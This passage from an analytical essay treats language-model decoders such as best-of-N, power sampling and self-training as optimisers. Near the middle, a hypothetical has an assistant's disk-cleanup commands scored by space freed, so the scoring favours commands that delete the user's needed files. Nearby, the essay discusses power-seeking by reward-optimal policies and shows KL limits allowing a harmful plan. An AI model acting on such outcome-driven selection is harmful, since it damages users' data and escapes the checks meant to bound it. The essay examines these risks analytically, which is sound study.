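where $s(v)$ is the model's score for a token, $\Omega$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. The decoder may also have to choose from a restricted set of distributions. With $\lambda = 0$ the solution is greedy decoding. With negative entropy as the penalty, it is temperature sampling, as described earlier, and allowing only certain tokens gives top-k or top-p sampling. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the solution is a rule called sparsemax,

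$$q(v) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\max\left(0,\, s(v) - \eta\right)$$

where $\eta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0, a weight of 2 gives $\eta = 1.5$ and probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Ji and colleagues conclude that decoders differ in what they optimise, and sum up their message as "Decoding is not a hack; it is optimisation!" The mathematics is right, but it proves less than the slogan suggests. Plain sampling is among the solutions, with log-probabilities as scores, negative entropy as the penalty and a weight of 1. So is every other way of picking tokens. For any distribution $q^*$, the problem

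$$\max_q \; \sum_v q(v) \log q^*(v) + H(q)$$

has $q^*$ as its solution, because the expression equals minus the KL divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. Even a decoder that ignores the model and picks words by rolling dice solves the problem of maximising entropy. The same difficulty arose with the even-information objective for beam search, whose penalty restates what the algorithm does. A reader's comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the general point that having a utility function is an uninteresting property, because everything has one.

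Calling something an optimiser is informative only if the score helps to predict what it does. Yudkowsky suggests a similar test, in which stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of its future behaviour. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to the description.

Exact search passes this test. The description "returns the most probable text" correctly predicts its output for every prompt and every model, whereas "prints nothing" predicts its output for LLaMA-7B on only 70.7% of the 1,000 prompts that Yoshida and colleagues used. With plain sampling, naming a score doesn't predict the output any better than the model's own probabilities do. In the toy model, each full text takes about 100 bits to describe, with or without a score. Plain sampling can therefore formally solve an optimisation problem without being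 an optimiser in this sense.

The shared problem is more useful for designing new decoders. Ji and colleagues add a term that rewards covering good alternatives when the user draws several samples, and a penalty for departing from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0.9, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen maths model on MATH500 from 53.0% to 71.6%, while top-k sampling reached 56.2%. Most of the gain may come from offsetting the high temperature, since Karan and Du measured 69.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with low-temperature sampling alone.

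### From probable texts to effects in the world

Another objection is that these decoders optimise the probability of a text, while the word "optimiser" suggests a system that steers the world towards some state. A beam search that returns a blank translation hasn't changed anything outside the computer.

Probable text can be of little use for a task. Josifoski and colleagues separate the likelihood a model assigns to an output from the output's utility, which is how good it is for the task. They imagine a model trained before Joe Biden became US president and ask it for the shortest first name of a president. Greedy decoding returns "James", because its first token is the most probable. Beam search finds "John", which is more probable as a complete answer. The right answer is "Joe", but the model gives it a very low probability, so a better search for probable text doesn't help.

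Likelihood can come closer to utility if the prompt changes what the model is predicting. Suppose a model has learned from plans that carry a label for success or failure. Asking it to continue after the label "success" gives

$$p(y \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(y)\, P(\text{success} \mid y)}{P(\text{success})}$$

Sampling from a model conditioned on success gives the same distribution as drawing plans from the unconditioned model until one succeeds. If one plan in 1,000 succeeds, every output has a selection strength of about 10 bits, with success as the score and the unconditioned model as the default. The decoder is still plain sampling, and no search happens outside the model. Plain sampling adds no selection to the distribution it samples from, but a prompt can already have moved that distribution towards a goal.

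Given the words "this plan succeeded", the model predicts what tends to follow them in its data, which includes boasts and fiction as well as plans that worked. Josifoski and colleagues describe prompting as a way to align likelihood with utility, and suggest that this may explain why it works. How much real success such a prompt brings depends on how accurate claims of success are in the data.

A reward can depend more directly on the world. A best-of-N decoder for code might run each candidate program and keep the one that passes the most tests, so the score depends on what the programs do.

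The difference matters in practice when other software executes the text. For example, an assistant might write commands to free space on a full disk, which a program then runs. Best-of-32 would favour short, common commands if it scored them by likelihood, but if it scored them by space freed, it would favour those that delete the most data, including files the user needs. The average selection strength is about 5.9 bits either way, but only scoring by space freed selects commands for their effect. The $N$-times limit still applies, so if 1 in 10,000 sampled commands wipes the disk, best-of-32 chooses one at most 0.32% of the time.

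Worries about powerful optimisers mostly concern systems that choose actions to maximise long-term reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites a formal result that reward-optimal policies tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal. It also cites an argument that making long-term reward nearly certain would require extensive control over threats to the system, including threats from people. Neither applies to a decoder that searches for probable text, because its score doesn't depend on what happens after the text is finished. Both come closer to applying to a decoder that scores plans by their long-term outcomes.

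The same paper describes a common safeguard, which is to limit the KL divergence from a familiar base policy. It calls this a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophe, though it means giving up the best policies. One weakness of such a limit is that it doesn't take harm into account. On the toy model, a cap of 10 nats rules out returning the same full text every time, which is harmless but has a divergence of 69.3 nats. The cap allows the decoder to return a blank every time, because the divergence is only 9.2 nats. Always returning a harmful plan that the model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have the same divergence of 9.2 nats, however much damage the plan did.

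### Search inside the network

In beam search and best-of-N, a program outside the network calls the model and compares the results. Anyone with access to that program can read its code or switch it off. A network might also learn to search internally while it computes the probabilities for a single token. That search would be harder to notice, and switching to plain sampling wouldn't remove it.

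In 2020, John Maxwell argued on an online AI safety forum that training might push a model like GPT-3 towards something resembling beam search, because knowing how a sentence will continue helps to predict its next word. He worried that the network could then use such a general search on problems other than predicting text.

The blogger nostalgebraist replied that looking ahead gains little in language. He compared it to weather forecasting, where even the best possible forecast quickly loses accuracy further ahead. People write to tell readers things they couldn't have worked out from the earlier text, and the model can't identify the writer with certainty. Its predicted continuation soon departs from what the author wrote, so exploring long continuations would be mostly wasted effort.

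Another participant argued that a perfect next-token predictor can't benefit from looking ahead at all. Its probability for a token $v$ after the text $h$ already includes every possible future $u$:

$$p(v \mid h) = \sum_u p(v, u \mid h)$$

Maxwell accepted this for a perfect predictor, but he was concerned that training an imperfect one might favour lookahead as a way to compute better probabilities. Others in the debate observed that even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

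Training on log-loss can reward a network for considering several futures and weighting them correctly, because the formula adds up the probabilities of all the futures. But training penalises an internal search for the single most probable future, which is what beam search looks for. In Murray and Chiang's helicopter example, the most probable phrase is "an autogyro", although "a" is the more likely first word, with probability 0.6. A network that searched for the most probable phrase and predicted its first word would be wrong 60% of the time, and if it gave "an" all the probability, its log-loss would be infinite.

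Later work has found some planning inside a language model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it had internal signals for possible rhyming words before it began the second line. When they suppressed one of those words or replaced it with another, the model often wrote a different line that led up to a different ending.

This is good evidence that a network can prepare for a word several tokens ahead, and it counts against a strong reading of nostalgebraist's reply. But rhyme is a favourable case, because the form constrains the end of a line much more than ordinary prose does. The experiment also doesn't show that the network compares whole texts by probability. People who write couplets think of the rhyme in advance, so doing the same should help a network predict couplets.

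### Moving the search into the weights

An outer search can also become part of the model. If developers train the model on the texts that a search selects, the model learns to produce similar texts without the search.

Huang and colleagues analyse this as sharpening, their term for any process that moves a model towards texts that the model itself scores more highly. In their main case, the score is the log-probability of the whole text. Training can't create information that the model lacks, so they attribute any improvement to the difference between finding an answer and checking it. Finding the most probable text can be extremely hard, while computing the probability of a given text is easy. Training does the work of searching once, in advance. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise describes the gain as making good solutions easier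 to sample.

They study two methods. One draws $N$ samples for each prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes the model on the results with ordinary log-loss. The other uses reinforcement learning to maximise the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. As with the aligned models described earlier, the ideal result is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With $r(y) = \log p(y)$, this becomes

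$$p(y)\, e^{\log p(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

which is the power distribution again. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gives an exponent of 3.

Their theory assumes that the most probable response is worth finding. It also treats responses as sequences of a fixed length, so it doesn't cover outputs that end early, such as the toy model's blank, unless one pads short texts. In their experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, and Phi-3.5-Mini's correct answers to mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones. But that comparison pools answers to different problems, and Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness among answers to the same question.

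In the toy model, suppose developers draw batches of 32 texts, keep the most probable text from each batch and train a new model that reproduces the kept texts perfectly. They then repeat the process with the new model.

| Rounds of training | Blanks among plain samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 96% |

Three rounds of best-of-32 have the same effect as one round of best-of-32,768, because the limits multiply. The final model is perfectly calibrated to its last training set, and its decoder is plain sampling, yet almost everything it writes is blank. A blank has a selection strength of 0.06 bits measured against this model and 13.3 bits measured against the original. We therefore have to keep an earlier model as the reference to detect selection that has moved into the weights.

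*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the power distribution. The model being trained writes 16 candidate answers in blocks of 64 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model weights these answers towards the power distribution with an exponent of 4, and the model being trained then learns from them in proportion to their weights. The method uses no answer key or reward model.

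A plot of the trained model's next-token log-probabilities against the original's shows how much training sharpened the model's distribution. If training has raised the original probabilities to a power $a$, the points fall on a line with slope $a$. The fitted slope ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, depending on how tightly a second term in the loss held the model to the original at low temperature. A slope above 1 means that plain sampling from the trained model already draws from a sharper distribution than plain sampling from the original.

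The accuracy figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.25, so they combine the sharpening learned in training with further sharpening by the decoder. If the model learned an exponent of 2, sampling at that temperature amounts to an exponent of 8 on the original next-token probabilities. On MATH500, the trained model gained up to 23.0 points over the untrained one at the same temperature. A single answer from the trained model scored 2.4 points above published power sampling with 64 candidates, but the standard error of such comparisons is about 2.9 points, so the two are hard to tell apart.

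Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had to prevent short answers from gaining weight relative to longer ones. A finished candidate normally keeps its weight while the others go on losing theirs, so their method reduces its weight by the average loss of the unfinished ones. In the toy model, this would remove the blank's entire advantage. It also means the training target is no longer the exact power distribution, which would favour the blank.

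*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the power distribution favours shorter texts, and that particle samplers and best-of-N avoid this bias because they don't reach that distribution. This supports the earlier suspicion that the samplers work partly because they approximate it poorly. The paper's own method, Power-RLOO, approximates the distribution more closely but scored 43.6% on MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini, against 46.6% for the particle method Power-SMC. The paper concludes that faithful sharpening helps only when the original model is already reasonably good at the task.

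Current assistants have also been trained to favour some outputs over others, usually based on human preference or whether an answer is correct. The claim that plain sampling does not select outputs by a score therefore fits a base model much better than an assistant, whose plain samples can reflect a great deal of selection during training.
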